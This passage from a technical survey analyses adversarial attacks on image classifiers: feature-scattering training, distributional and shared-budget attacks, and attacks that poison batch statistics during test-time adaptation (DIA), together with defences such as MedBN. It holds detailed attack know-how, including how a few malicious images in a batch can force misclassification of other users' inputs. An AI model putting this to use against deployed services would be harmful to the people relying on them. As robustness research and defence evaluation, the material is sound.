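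Smoothing therefore makes the switch gradual instead of sudden, so the mixed derivative reflects the coupling. If $\lambda$ is very large, $s$ stays at one half whatever the attack does, so every pair has the same fixed weight and the loss is separable again.

At $\lambda = 0.01$, only images with nearly interchangeable features interact. In a trained classifier, these are probably images of the same class.

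### Feature scattering as a training method

One training step runs as follows:

1. Move each image to a random point within its budget, which is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.
2. Compute the features of the clean and perturbed images, the costs and the smoothed matching.
3. Move every pixel by 8 along the sign of the gradient of $D$, and project each image back into its own budget.
4. Update the network to lower the classification loss on the perturbed images, using their labels.

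As in U-PGD, the random start keeps the attack from beginning where the distance is zero, its minimum. The attack takes only one step, so the matching at the random start determines the direction of that step. Noise this small probably leaves most images closest to their own originals, except those with near-duplicates in the batch.

The training problem is bilevel, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another with its own objective:

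$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta, x_i^*, y_i) \quad\text{where}\quad (x_1^*,\dots,x_n^*) = \arg\max_{x_1',\dots,x_n'} D_\theta$$

Ordinary adversarial training minimizes the maximum loss over the allowed perturbations, so if that maximum is computed exactly and is low, the loss is low everywhere in the budget. Feature scattering does not guarantee this, because the attack raises $D$ while training lowers $L$, and the perturbation with the largest $D$ may not be the one with the highest $L$.

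Zhang and Wang separated the objectives to avoid what they call label leaking. An attack computed from the label can leave a pattern that reveals the label, so the network learns to classify from the perturbation instead of the image. They also wanted perturbations that did not all point towards the current decision boundary. Replacing $D$ with the summed classification loss would give ordinary adversarial training.

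### Robust accuracy, as reported and re-evaluated

Zhang and Wang trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with a perturbation budget of 8. In the table, CW is PGD with a loss based on the gap between class scores. The last four rows are Zhang and Wang's own variants, which use the same settings but different perturbations or matchings.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 100 steps |
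|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 85.7% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| Each image matched to itself | 87.4% | 57.5% | 56.0% | 50.6% |
| Every pair weighted equally | 90.0% | 57.1% | 54.7% | 51.4% |
| Attack on the classification loss | 86.9% | 56.0% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Random noise | 95.3% | 29.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |

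Both alternative matchings give separable losses, so these rows are nearly a controlled test of coupling. Optimal transport beats them by about 13 points under 20-step PGD, which at face value would be strong evidence that coupling helps.

Later evaluation casts doubt on the robustness that Zhang and Wang reported for their feature-scattering model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the model at 89.98% clean accuracy and 36.64% robust accuracy for the same perturbation budget. This robust accuracy is 34 points below the figure under 20-step PGD and 24 points below the lowest figure in Zhang and Wang's own tests. The top-ranked model on RobustBench reaches 73.71% robust accuracy, with a larger network and 300 million additional synthetic training images.

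The leaderboard's standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020 and Fan and colleagues used on AdvCL. It combines versions of PGD that have an adaptive step size and use two different losses, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and a black-box attack called Square (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025, *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*).

The gap means that PGD had missed many adversarial images. Two of Zhang and Wang's own results were signs of this problem. A network trained on random noise kept 29.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while the standard network had none. Noise is a weak defence against a gradient attack, so the other training settings may have made the gradients less informative, possibly the heavy label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the true class to the others. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs,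 the feature-scattering model's accuracy also fell from 62.9% to 52.0% when PGD took 100 steps instead of 20.

They checked for misleading gradients by transferring attacks from other networks. Accuracy was 89.0% on images made by running 20-step PGD on an undefended network, and 81.6% on images made using a second network trained with feature scattering. Both attacks were much weaker than PGD on the model itself, so they could not reveal adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

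Other defences of the period lost as much robust accuracy, so the loss can't clearly be attributed to coupling. Bilateral adversarial training, which perturbs labels as well as images, kept 57.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD in Zhang and Wang's comparison. RobustBench lists a model trained with the same method, which has slightly higher clean accuracy, at 29.35% robust accuracy. According to the paper *RobustBench*, AutoAttack lowered the robustness estimates of almost all the defences in a large study.

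The results show only that a network can do well against a coupled surrogate and against PGD while remaining easy to fool. The 13-point advantage of optimal transport also can't be interpreted without AutoAttack results for the two separable variants, because the misleading part of the score may differ between variants.

Surrogate losses can be misleading even without coupling. Le and colleagues prove that ranking models by a worst-case loss always agrees with ranking them by robust accuracy only if the loss is essentially a count of errors. For example, with ten classes, a network that always scores the true class slightly above nine tied rivals classifies every sample correctly, yet its cross-entropy is about $\log 10 = 2.30$. Cross-entropy is lower, about $\log 2 = 0.69$, for a network that misclassifies every sample by always scoring one wrong class slightly above the true one, with the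 rest far behind.

### Deriving an interaction from a gradient flow

Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, objected that PGD perturbs each image independently and so does not optimise over the data distribution. Their attack, DAA, assigns an energy to a distribution $\mu$ of perturbed images and tries to raise it:

$$E(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[L(x)] + c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,p), \qquad p(x)\propto \exp(-L(x))$$

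Here $L(x)$ is the classification loss, $p$ puts more probability on images with low loss, and $c$ weights the Kullback–Leibler term. A Wasserstein gradient flow raises the energy $E$ by giving every point of the distribution a velocity. The velocity at $x$ is the gradient, with respect to $x$, of the rate at which $E$ changes as mass is added there.

For the expected loss, mass added at $x$ contributes $L(x)$, so the velocity is $\nabla L(x)$. Each image therefore follows its own gradient, as in PGD, even though the problem is defined over a distribution. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) shows the matching result for signed gradients, where the curves of individual points describe the flow of the whole distribution.

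For the Kullback–Leibler term, the answer is $\log\mu(x) - \log p(x) + 1$, and the velocity is $\nabla\log\mu(x) + \nabla L(x)$. The density $\mu(x)$ depends on where all the images are, and this is the source of the interaction. A finite batch has no density, however, so Zheng and colleagues smooth the velocity with a kernel $K(x,\tilde x) = \exp(-\|x-\tilde x\|^2/h)$, which is close to 1 for nearby images and close to 0 for distant ones. Averaging over a batch of $M$ images and integrating by parts gives image $i$ the velocity

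$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[K(x_i,x_j)\,\nabla L(x_j) - \nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\Big]$$

The first part gives image $i$ a share of its neighbours' loss gradients, and the second pulls it towards those neighbours. This pull is consistent with the energy, because crowding the images together makes their distribution differ more from $p$.

The update that Zheng and colleagues published has a plus sign before the second part:

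$$x_i \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x_i + \alpha\operatorname{sign}\Big[\nabla L(x_i) + \frac{c}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(K(x_i,x_j)\nabla L(x_j) + \nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

This pushes neighbours apart, whereas ascent on the stated energy would pull them together. The published attack is better understood as PGD with two added interaction terms than as a solution of the distributional problem. It couples the images, since each update uses the current perturbed state of the others. It reduces to PGD when $c = 0$ or when the batch contains only one image.

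The shared-gradient term is usually small. Zheng and colleagues set $h$ to the squared median distance between images divided by $\log M$, so two images at the median distance have $K = 1/M$. In their best MNIST run, $M$ was 200 and $c$ was 1.1. The gradient of another image at the median distance then has a weight of about 0.00003, compared with 1.0055 for the image's own gradient. Even 199 such images with identical gradients would add only half a percent. But the term can still determine the sign step for a pixel whose own gradient is almost zero.

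Comparing all pairs in a whole test set takes a lot of computation, so the attack works on mini-batches of 100 to 200 images. It reshuffles the images between rounds so that each one is compared with different images.

### DAA against PGD

DAA's implementation clips each image to its own budget, and the victim classifies images one at a time. By the four-premise argument, attacking each image separately is therefore already optimal in principle, so DAA can outperform PGD only by searching more effectively for adversarial examples.

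Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges from Mądry's laboratory, which invited attacks on adversarially trained networks. Each challenge had a public network and a secret one. The table also includes results on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, for a network that Zheng and colleagues trained themselves. The table shows the attacked network's accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

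| Victim | Budget | Runs | PGD | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, secret network | 0.3 | Worst of 50 | 89.49% | 88.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | Worst of 10 | 68.54% | 65.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1 | 45.09% | 44.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 1 | 14.59% | 14.43% |

DAA lowered the accuracy of the public MNIST network to 88.7% with 50 restarts, and that of the secret CIFAR-10 network to 44.71% with 10 restarts. Zheng and colleagues report that it ranked first on both white-box leaderboards at the time.

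On MNIST, a single run of DAA lowered the model's accuracy to about 90.5%, compared with 92.5% for PGD. Restarts reduced DAA's lead from two points to 0.7, as one would expect if the interaction between samples mainly helps the search escape poor local maxima. PGD with momentum, which has no such interaction, lowered accuracy to 89.29%, closing part of the remaining gap.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the advantage was 11 images out of 10,000. With the CW loss, PGD was ahead by three images. Zheng and colleagues suggest that natural images are too varied for a mini-batch to represent their distribution well.

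The two attacks differ mainly in $c$, so this comparison tests interaction more directly than most of the training experiments do. The gain was modest on simple greyscale images and almost zero on photographs. DAA also lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy to 16.43%, but this provides little evidence about interaction because the comparison was with a one-step attack, which left accuracy at about 70%.

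### A budget that the images share

Images can also depend on one another through the constraint. Suppose that the attacker must keep

$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\delta_i\|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \epsilon$$

With $p = 1$, this limits the average movement, and with $p = 2$, the root mean square. As $p$ goes to infinity, it limits the largest movement, which is the usual per-image budget. Researchers call this a Wasserstein threat model, because the Wasserstein distance is the $p$-th root of the optimal transport distance with $\|x_i - x_j'\|^p$ as the cost. Samples do not normally trade places here, as they do in feature scattering, because different photographs lie much further apart than $\epsilon$ in pixel space, so the best match for a perturbed image is its own original.

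Suppose a classifier gets one image wrong once it is moved by 0.01 and another once it is moved by 0.05, and let $\epsilon = 0.03$. If $\epsilon$ limits the movement of each image separately, an attacker can fool the classifier only on the first. If it limits the average movement, the attacker can move the first image by 0.01 and use the remaining 0.02 to move the second by 0.05. The average is then exactly 0.03, and the classifier gets both images wrong.

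With $p = 2$, the squared movements may total at most 0.0018. The first image uses 0.0001 and the second needs 0.0025, so the attacker can't fully move both. The full threat model allows the attacker to divide an image's probability mass, in effect perturbing it only some of the time. The remaining 0.0017 is enough to move 68% of the second image's mass, so the expected error rate is 84%. If the first image had needed to move a distance of 0.03, or 0.0009 squared, the attacker could have moved only 36% of the second image's mass.

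Le and colleagues describe this as a fractional knapsack problem, a standard packing problem in which part of an item can be packed. The attacker fools the images closest to an error first and takes a fraction of the last one. The hard part is computing the exact distance to the nearest error for a neural network.

The loss in such an attack can be fully separable. The coupling test on the loss then detects no dependence between images, even though each image's best perturbation depends on how much of the shared movement limit the others use. In the dual form of the problem, a penalty $\lambda$ on movement replaces this limit. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, each image separately maximises $L(x_i+\delta_i) - \lambda\|\delta_i\|^p$, so the images influence one another only through $\lambda$.

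### Spending the shared budget

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, extended PGD to these threat models. If $g_i$ is the loss gradient for image $i$, their step in the maximum norm is

$$\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\Big(\frac{\|g_i\|_1}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}, \qquad \Upsilon = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\|g_i\|_1^q\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

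where $\|g_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. A projection then keeps the whole set within the shared budget. For infinite $p$, $q$ is 1, the factor in brackets disappears and the step is that of PGD. For $p = 2$, each image moves in proportion to its gradient. If two images have gradient sizes of 3 and 1 and the budget is 0.03, one full step moves them by 0.040 and 0.013. To first order, the average loss rises by 0.067, compared with 0.060 for equal steps.

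This rule gives the most movement to the images whose loss is steepest, which may not be the ones the attacker can still turn into errors. Cross-entropy often stays steep after the classifier has misclassified an image. If the first image in the example is already misclassified, its movement of 0.040 is wasted, and the second image gets less than half the movement an ordinary attack would give it.

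Bai and colleagues therefore built a loss, ReDLR, that is constant on misclassified images. On the rest, it uses the gap between the true class's score and the best rival's, divided by the spread of the top three scores. They averaged accuracy over leading networks from RobustBench, with $\epsilon = 8/255$:

| Attack | Limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Each image ($p=\infty$) | 57.66% |
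| Extended PGD, cross-entropy | Shared ($p=2$) | 61.32% |
| Extended PGD, same score-gap loss without the constant part | Shared ($p=2$) | 79.00% |
| Extended PGD, ReDLR | Shared ($p=2$) | 45.46% |

The shared limit allows every perturbation that the separate limits allow, so the best attack under it can't be weaker. But with the first two losses, the measured attack was weaker. The attack benefited from the extra freedom only with the loss that stops adding perturbation to images that are already misclassified.

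Le and colleagues went further by first collecting candidate perturbations for each image, then dividing the budget among them by linear programming. To find candidates, their method follows the gradient towards the most likely wrong classes. When it reaches a misclassified point, it repeatedly halves the interval between that point and the last correctly classified one to get as close to the boundary as possible.

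Le and colleagues tested their method on a small CIFAR-10 network with 84.59% clean accuracy. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 55.54% with a separate limit on each image. With $p = 2$, the attack of Bai and colleagues reduced it to 46.71%. Accuracy fell to 31.42% when that attack supplied candidate perturbations, including some from a larger budget, and the allocation across images was then optimised. Le and colleagues' search lowered it to 25.19%, and to 12.89% with $p = 1$. Dividing an image's mass among several perturbed points explains almost none of this, since the optimal solution needs at most one more perturbed point than there are images. The gains come from finding smaller perturbations that still cause errors and from allocating the budget better across images.

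Under an ordinary budget, which limits each image separately, Le and colleagues' search was weaker than AutoAttack, leaving accuracy at 58.54%, three points higher. Without that limit, their search can move a single image by up to four times $\epsilon$, or 32/255, which is easier to notice.

*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) applies a shared limit to attacks on networks that hedge financial positions, where each sample is a price path. It gives each path its own budget and direction, and the shared limit constrains only the budgets.

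In *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead train a network to move the whole data distribution towards its worst case. Linear programming finds perturbations only for the samples in the program, whereas the trained network can also perturb new ones. During training, the samples influence one another through the network's shared parameters, much as images do through a universal perturbation. After training, the network perturbs each new sample independently.

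## How the threat model changes

Most of the batch-wise attacks described so far are training techniques, and during training the attack code can access the whole batch. An attacker at test time may control only a few inputs and know nothing about the rest. Access to the whole batch helps an attacker only if the attacker's goal depends on several inputs together, or if the victim model's output for one input depends on the others.

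### What the attacker has to control and know

An attack that makes full use of the batch rests on four assumptions:

1. The attacker controls some or all of the inputs.
2. The attacker knows the companion samples well enough to compute the loss.
3. The same inputs reach the victim together.
4. The attacker's goal is defined on the batch.

Adversarial training automatically meets all four conditions because the training code, rather than an outside attacker, makes the perturbations. The code chooses the batch, holds every image in memory, and perturbs the images and passes them to the encoder together, with the batch loss as its objective. An encoder trained this way may still face a test-time attacker who perturbs one image at a time. If the four premises for separate attacks hold, that attacker does no worse by ignoring the other images, so tests of the encoder should include strong instance-wise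 attacks.

At test time, the attacker can compute the loss on a different batch of images from the one the victim processes. If the victim classifies each photograph separately, the attacker can add 127 public photographs to their own, raise a coupled loss on all 128 and submit only one. This requires no access to other users' inputs, and it doesn't matter how the victim batches them. But if the victim normalises over its batch, the attacker has to place inputs in that batch and predict what else will be in it.

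A universal perturbation or a shared budget also links the inputs, but it does so by constraining the attacker, so the victim can process each input separately.

### When success is a relation between inputs

A face-verification system compares two photographs and accepts them as showing the same person if their representations are close enough. Usually one photograph is already on file, and the attacker can perturb only the other. The attack is then an instance-wise problem with a fixed target, like the impersonation attack on an encoder. It becomes a joint problem if the attacker supplies both photographs, for example by enrolling one and presenting the other later.

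Suppose two images have clean representations at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the system accepts them as a match if their representations are less than 1 apart. Within the budget, the attacker can move the first to (4, 0) or (5, 4), and the second to (6, 0) or (5, 4). If each attack aims at the other image's clean representation, the first image moves to (4, 0) and the second to (6, 0). They are then 2 apart, so the system rejects them. Moving both to (5, 4) would give a perfect match. Updating one image at a time doesn't find this solution, because moving either image alone to (5, 4) increases the distance from 2 to 4.1.

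The same example shows a limit of the overlap risk that Petrov and Kwiatkowska use to evaluate encoders. They compute it by aiming each attack at the other image's clean representation, so they would find no overlap here, even though an attacker can give both images the same representation.

A goal that involves many inputs can still split into a separate goal for each input. Suppose an attacker controls ten images in a search engine's database and wants to push the correct result out of the top ten. Each of the ten images has to be closer to the query than the correct result is. Whether one image achieves this doesn't depend on the other nine, so attacking each image separately is optimal.

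In clustering, the right position for one adversarial image can depend on where the attacker puts another. Suppose an algorithm puts two points in the same group whenever a chain of steps, each no longer than 2, connects them. Two groups lie at 0 and 5 on a line, and the attacker wants to merge them using two images. Neither image can merge the groups alone. If the first image is at 1, the second has to be at exactly 3. If the first is at 2, the second can be anywhere from 3 to 4.

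Deep metric learning trains the encoders behind many such systems. It uses labels to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) identified the main difficulty in making these encoders robust: the loss for one image depends on other images. In the contrastive loss they used, the loss for a pair is the distance between the two representations if the classes match, and a constant minus the distance if they don't.

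Their attack at test time is nevertheless instance-wise. The system labels a query with the class of its nearest image in a reference set, and the attacker perturbs the query but not the reference set. Panum and colleagues tested ordinary encoders on three image datasets and measured how often the nearest reference image had the correct class. Accuracy was at least 59.1% on clean queries and at most 4.0% under PGD.

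For training, they considered three formulations. The first perturbs all the images at once:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{z_1,\dots,z_n}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\ell(\theta, z_i, S)$$

where each $z_i$ lies within the budget around $x_i$, and $\hat\ell$ averages the loss of $z_i$ over its pairs with the dataset $S$. Panum and colleagues rejected this formulation as too expensive because it perturbs the entire dataset together. Their description implies a jointly coupled loss. Read literally, however, the formula keeps $S$ clean, so each term contains one perturbed image and the maximum splits into $n$ separate problems. The loss is jointly coupled only if $S$ stands for the perturbed images.

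The second formulation moves the maximum inside the sum and chooses a separate perturbation for one image in each pair. The same image can then have a different perturbation in every pair, but a real attacker could give it only one. Suppose an image's representation is at 0 on a line and can move by 1 in either direction, while two images of its class lie at −3 and 3. With a different perturbation for each pair, both distances can rise to 4, for a total of 8. With one perturbation, the total is always 6, because moving away from one image brings it closer to the other.

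The third formulation adds a penalty on the largest distance an attack can move an image's representation from its clean position. The attack that finds this distance does not use the other images in the batch.

Panum and colleagues trained with the second and third formulations, neither of which perturbs several images jointly. On the SOP dataset, with a maximum-norm budget of 0.01, accuracy under attack reached 53.6%, compared with 71.8% on clean images for the best standard encoder. As with the CLIP encoder FARE, a large gain in robustness didn't require a joint attack.

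### When the victim adapts to its batch

A classifier trained on clear photographs may perform badly on photographs taken in fog. Test-time adaptation tries to correct this by updating the model on the unlabelled batch it is about to classify. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adaptation method TENT reduced the error rate from 43.8% for an unadapted network to 19.7% on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and weather effects.

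The simplest method, TeBN, replaces the mean and variance stored in each batch-normalisation layer with those of the test batch. TENT also changes the layers' learned scale and shift, using a gradient step that lowers the entropy of the predictions and so makes the model more confident. Other methods train the model using its own predictions as labels.

All these methods break the assumption that the victim model processes each input separately. For example, suppose a batch of 200 images contains 190 benign images and ten from an attacker. Across the benign images, one activation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The target is one of these images, and its activation is 0.4. Without an attack, normalisation leaves it at 0.4. The attacker sets the activation to 10 in the other ten images, which raises the batch mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 2.39, so normalisation changes the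 target's activation to −0.04. If the next layer discards negative values, the target loses this feature even though its pixels are unchanged.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia et al., 2023) introduces the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA), which exploits this weakness. The attacker adds malicious images to a test batch so that the model misclassifies other people's images. An ordinary adversarial attack harms only the input it perturbs.

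The attacker knows the model's parameters just before adaptation and can read, but not change, the benign images in the batch. The attacker has no access to the training data. Wu and colleagues give a malicious insider as an example of such an attacker. In most experiments, the attacker can perturb the malicious images by any amount, as long as they remain valid images.

Let $X_m$ be the malicious images, $X_b$ the benign ones and $X = X_m \cup X_b$ the full batch. The model has normalisation statistics $s(X)$ computed from the batch, parameters $\theta_u$ that adaptation updates, and parameters $\theta_c$ that stay constant. The attacker solves

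$$\min_{X_m}\; L_{\text{att}}\big(f(\cdot\,;\theta_u^*, s(X), \theta_c)\big)
\quad\text{where}\quad
\theta_u^* = \arg\min_{\theta_u} L_{\text{TTA}}(X;\theta_u, s(X),\theta_c)$$

The attacker's problem is bilevel because the victim adapts by minimising $L_{\text{TTA}}$, and the attacker must account for the result when choosing images. The malicious images both shift the statistics $s(X)$ and change the updated parameters $\theta_u^*$.

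Differentiating through the inner problem is expensive, so Wu and colleagues simplify it. Adaptation usually takes just one small gradient step per batch, so they treat $\theta_u^*$ as equal to $\theta_u$. The statistics need no inner optimisation, because they are a direct function of the batch. The attack is then ordinary PGD on the malicious images:

1. Combine the current malicious images with the benign ones.
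2. Recompute the mean and variance in every normalisation layer.
3. Compute the attack loss on the benign images the attacker cares about.
4. Move the malicious images along the sign of the gradient to lower that loss, and keep the pixel values valid.

The simplified attack worked at least as well as the bilevel one, and it doesn't require the attacker to know which adaptation method the victim uses. For a network without batch normalisation, the attacker has to include the parameter update again, because the malicious images would otherwise have no effect.

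The attack loss depends on the goal:

| Goal | Quantity that the attacker lowers |
|---|---|
| Targeted | The classification loss of one benign image on a chosen wrong label |
| Indiscriminate | Minus the classification loss of all benign images on their true labels |
| Stealthy targeted | The targeted loss, plus $\omega$ times the loss of the other benign images on their true labels |

The last two goals require the attacker to know or guess the labels of the benign images as well as their pixels.

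### What a few malicious images can do

Wu and colleagues tested six adaptation methods with batches of 200. In each trial, they picked a benign image and a wrong label at random. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest success rate among the six methods.

| Malicious images | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | – | – | 57.9–80.8% |
| 10 (5%) | 23.2–25.9% | 26.1–46.8% | 92.8–99.5% |
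| 20 (10%) | 45.7–55.5% | 71.6–93.7% | 100% |
| 40 (20%) | 82.9–92.8% | 99.9–100% | – |

The best-known result, over 92% success with 5% malicious images, applies only to ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, attacks with the same share of malicious images succeed about a quarter of the time. The networks, image sizes and number of classes all differ between the two benchmarks, so these results don't show what makes ImageNet-C easier to attack. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with more normalisation layers are more vulnerable. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C under TeBN, the attack succeeded on 92.8% of targets for a network with 28 such layers and 79.1% for one with 16.

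Under TeBN, the indiscriminate attack raised the error on benign CIFAR-10-C images from 10.7% to 28.0% with 40 malicious images, and on benign ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0% with 20. The stealthy version of the targeted attack, with $\omega = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10-C, still succeeded more than 75% of the time while lowering accuracy on the other benign images by only about two points.

Unusual-looking images might alert the operator, so Wu and colleagues also limited how much they changed the images. With a budget of 8/255, the attack needed 32 malicious images instead of about ten to reach nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C. They also optimised artificial snow and fog and added the resulting images to batches with the same kind of weather. Under TeBN, these attacks used 20 malicious images and succeeded on 64% of targets in snow and 84% in fog.

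An attacker can find it hard to get enough images into one batch. Suppose a service fills batches of 200 at random from a large stream and the attacker sends 1% of the requests. A batch then contains two malicious images on average, and only about one batch in 25,000 contains ten or more. The attacker could raise the share by sending a burst of requests, but would still have to see the other 190 images before the model processed them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge may be difficult to obtain. They suggest optimising the expected loss over public images instead, and leave this to future work.

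### Extending the framework to a model that takes a batch

Petrov and Kwiatkowska's definition doesn't cover DIA, because their $f$ maps one input to one representation. A model that adapts to its batch has to be a function $F$ from a batch $X$ of $N$ inputs to $N$ outputs, where each output $F(X)_i$ can depend on every input. If $F(X)_i = f(x_i)$ for every $i$, this reduces to the original framework.

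With this change, the gradient of a batch loss for input $k$ becomes

$$g_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial F(X)_i}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \bar{\mathcal{L}}}{\partial F(X)_i}$$

In the original framework, only the term with $i = k$ can be nonzero. In a targeted DIA, the loss contains only the target's output, and the attacker perturbs other images. The entire gradient therefore comes from terms that the original framework sets to zero.

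The batch-wise update moves every input, so it also has to be restricted to the malicious inputs, the only ones DIA moves. Methods such as TENT carry updated parameters over to the next batch, so a full description of $F$ would include the model's state and the malicious images in earlier batches.

If the definition kept $f$ as it is and put the adaptation inside the loss, $f$ would no longer be the model that makes the predictions, and the definition would not show the dependence that makes the attack work.

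The coupling test also needs care here because it compares perturbations. If the attacker controls a single malicious image, there is only one perturbation, yet it can change the predictions for 199 other images. With several malicious images, the shared mean and variance couple the perturbations, so the best change to one image depends on how far the others have shifted those statistics.

### Defending the batch statistics

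Wu and colleagues tried three defences. One was to start from an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet-C under TeBN, this lowered the success rate by about 80 points with eight malicious images, but 32 still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Another was to mix the stored training statistics with those of the test batch:

$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_{\text{train}} + (1-\tau)\mu_{\text{test}}$$

and likewise for the variance. A larger $\tau$ gives the attacker less influence but also reduces the benefit of adaptation. With $\tau = 0.6$ and an adversarially trained network, 20 malicious images succeeded about 20% of the time. The third defence used only training statistics in the last few layers, where the attack shifts the statistics most. Wu and colleagues concluded that none of this fully solves the problem, because an attacker can add more images.

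*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) instead replaces the batch mean with the median. A single malicious value can move the mean as far as the attacker likes, but the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as malicious values are in the minority. In the earlier example with ten malicious activations of 10, the mean moves to 0.5, but the median only to about 0.07 if the benign activations follow a normal distribution. With 40 malicious activations, the mean moves to 2 and the median to about 0.32.

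MedBN still computes the spread as an average, taken over squared distances from the median:

$$\rho^2 = \operatorname{mean}\big[(z-\eta)^2\big], \qquad \eta = \operatorname{median}(z)$$

Park and colleagues' theorem about the median doesn't cover $\rho$. A single extreme activation can make $\rho$ arbitrarily large and push every other normalised activation towards zero. In the example with ten malicious images, $\rho$ is 2.43, and the target's activation becomes 0.14, keeping its sign but losing two thirds of its size. Park and colleagues also tried measuring spread with the median. This defended well but reduced accuracy substantially, so they kept the average.

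In their tests, MedBN made targeted attacks much less successful. The figures below are for TeBN with batches of 200 images, of which 40 were malicious for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet-C.

| Dataset | Attack success, mean | Attack success, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
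| ImageNet-C | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

MedBN raised the error on clean batches only slightly, except on ImageNet-C, where the error rose by three points. It helped less against indiscriminate attacks. On CIFAR-10-C, it reduced the error under attack from 31.0% to 22.3%, which is still seven points above the error without an attack. Smaller batches gave no protection. With batches of 16 and about 20% malicious images, targeted attacks succeeded 84.6% of the time with the mean and 29.1% with the median.

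A moving average over many batches was about as effective on CIFAR-10-C. When each batch contributed only 20% of the new statistics, the attack succeeded 18.2% of the time with the ordinary mean and 8.7% with the median added. A moving average adapts more slowly when conditions change, whereas the median uses only the current batch.

These results depend on how well the attack can optimise against a median. The attacker in the main tests knew about MedBN, but the gradient of a median passes only through the middle activation, so it gives PGD little information about how to move the median. Park and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which keeps the malicious median close to the benign one. Against TENT with MedBN, it succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the standard attack. Because the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, its low success rate is weak evidence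 of robustness. A stronger test could target the spread, which the median doesn't protect, or use a search that needs no gradients.

Avoiding batch statistics removes the problem. Some adaptation methods use one image at a time and predict independently, but Wu and colleagues note that these methods usually perform worse.

### An attacker who can't see the other inputs

Su and colleagues object that DIA assumes the attacker knows too much. The model runs on a provider's servers and its parameters change with every batch, so an outsider wouldn't know their current values. Cloud services also don't normally show users one another's inputs. Repeated queries from one user could raise an alarm, so Su and colleagues count every query against the attacker's budget.

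The attacker knows the architecture and the initial parameters, which are often public, but sees the model's outputs only for their own inputs. The attacker trains a local copy, called a surrogate, to match those outputs and uses it to craft the malicious images. Because the benign images are unavailable, the attacker computes the attack loss on the malicious images. A penalty keeps the internal features of the malicious images close to those of ordinary images, so that damage to the model's handling of the malicious images also affects benign ones.

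Su and colleagues use two attack losses. The high-entropy attack makes the model spread its prediction evenly over the wrong classes, which produces large, misleading updates in methods that minimise entropy. The low-entropy attack makes the model confident in one wrong class and assigns a different wrong class to each true class. This second attack can get past filters that reject uncertain predictions.

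The table shows the error on benign CIFAR-10-C images when the attacks are spread evenly over the test stream. The DIA column gives results for a modified version of DIA that uses half of the attacker's own images in place of the hidden benign ones.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Modified DIA | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
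| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 17.0% | 19.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation is more robust than earlier work suggested. That holds for CoTTA and ROID, which average the model's parameters over time and lost less than three points, but not for TENT. Under the high-entropy attack, TENT's error was far above the 43.8% of the same network without adaptation. On ImageNet-C, however, the unadapted network's error was 82.1%, and every adapted model they tested had a lower error even under attack.

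Hiding the current parameters gave little protection. In the low-entropy attack on TENT, the error was 56.8% when the attacker had the current model, 54.1% with the surrogate, and 38.1% with only the initial model. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern for DIA against TENT with ordinary batch normalisation, where targeted success fell from 72.4% to 53.7% when the attacker used the initial parameters.

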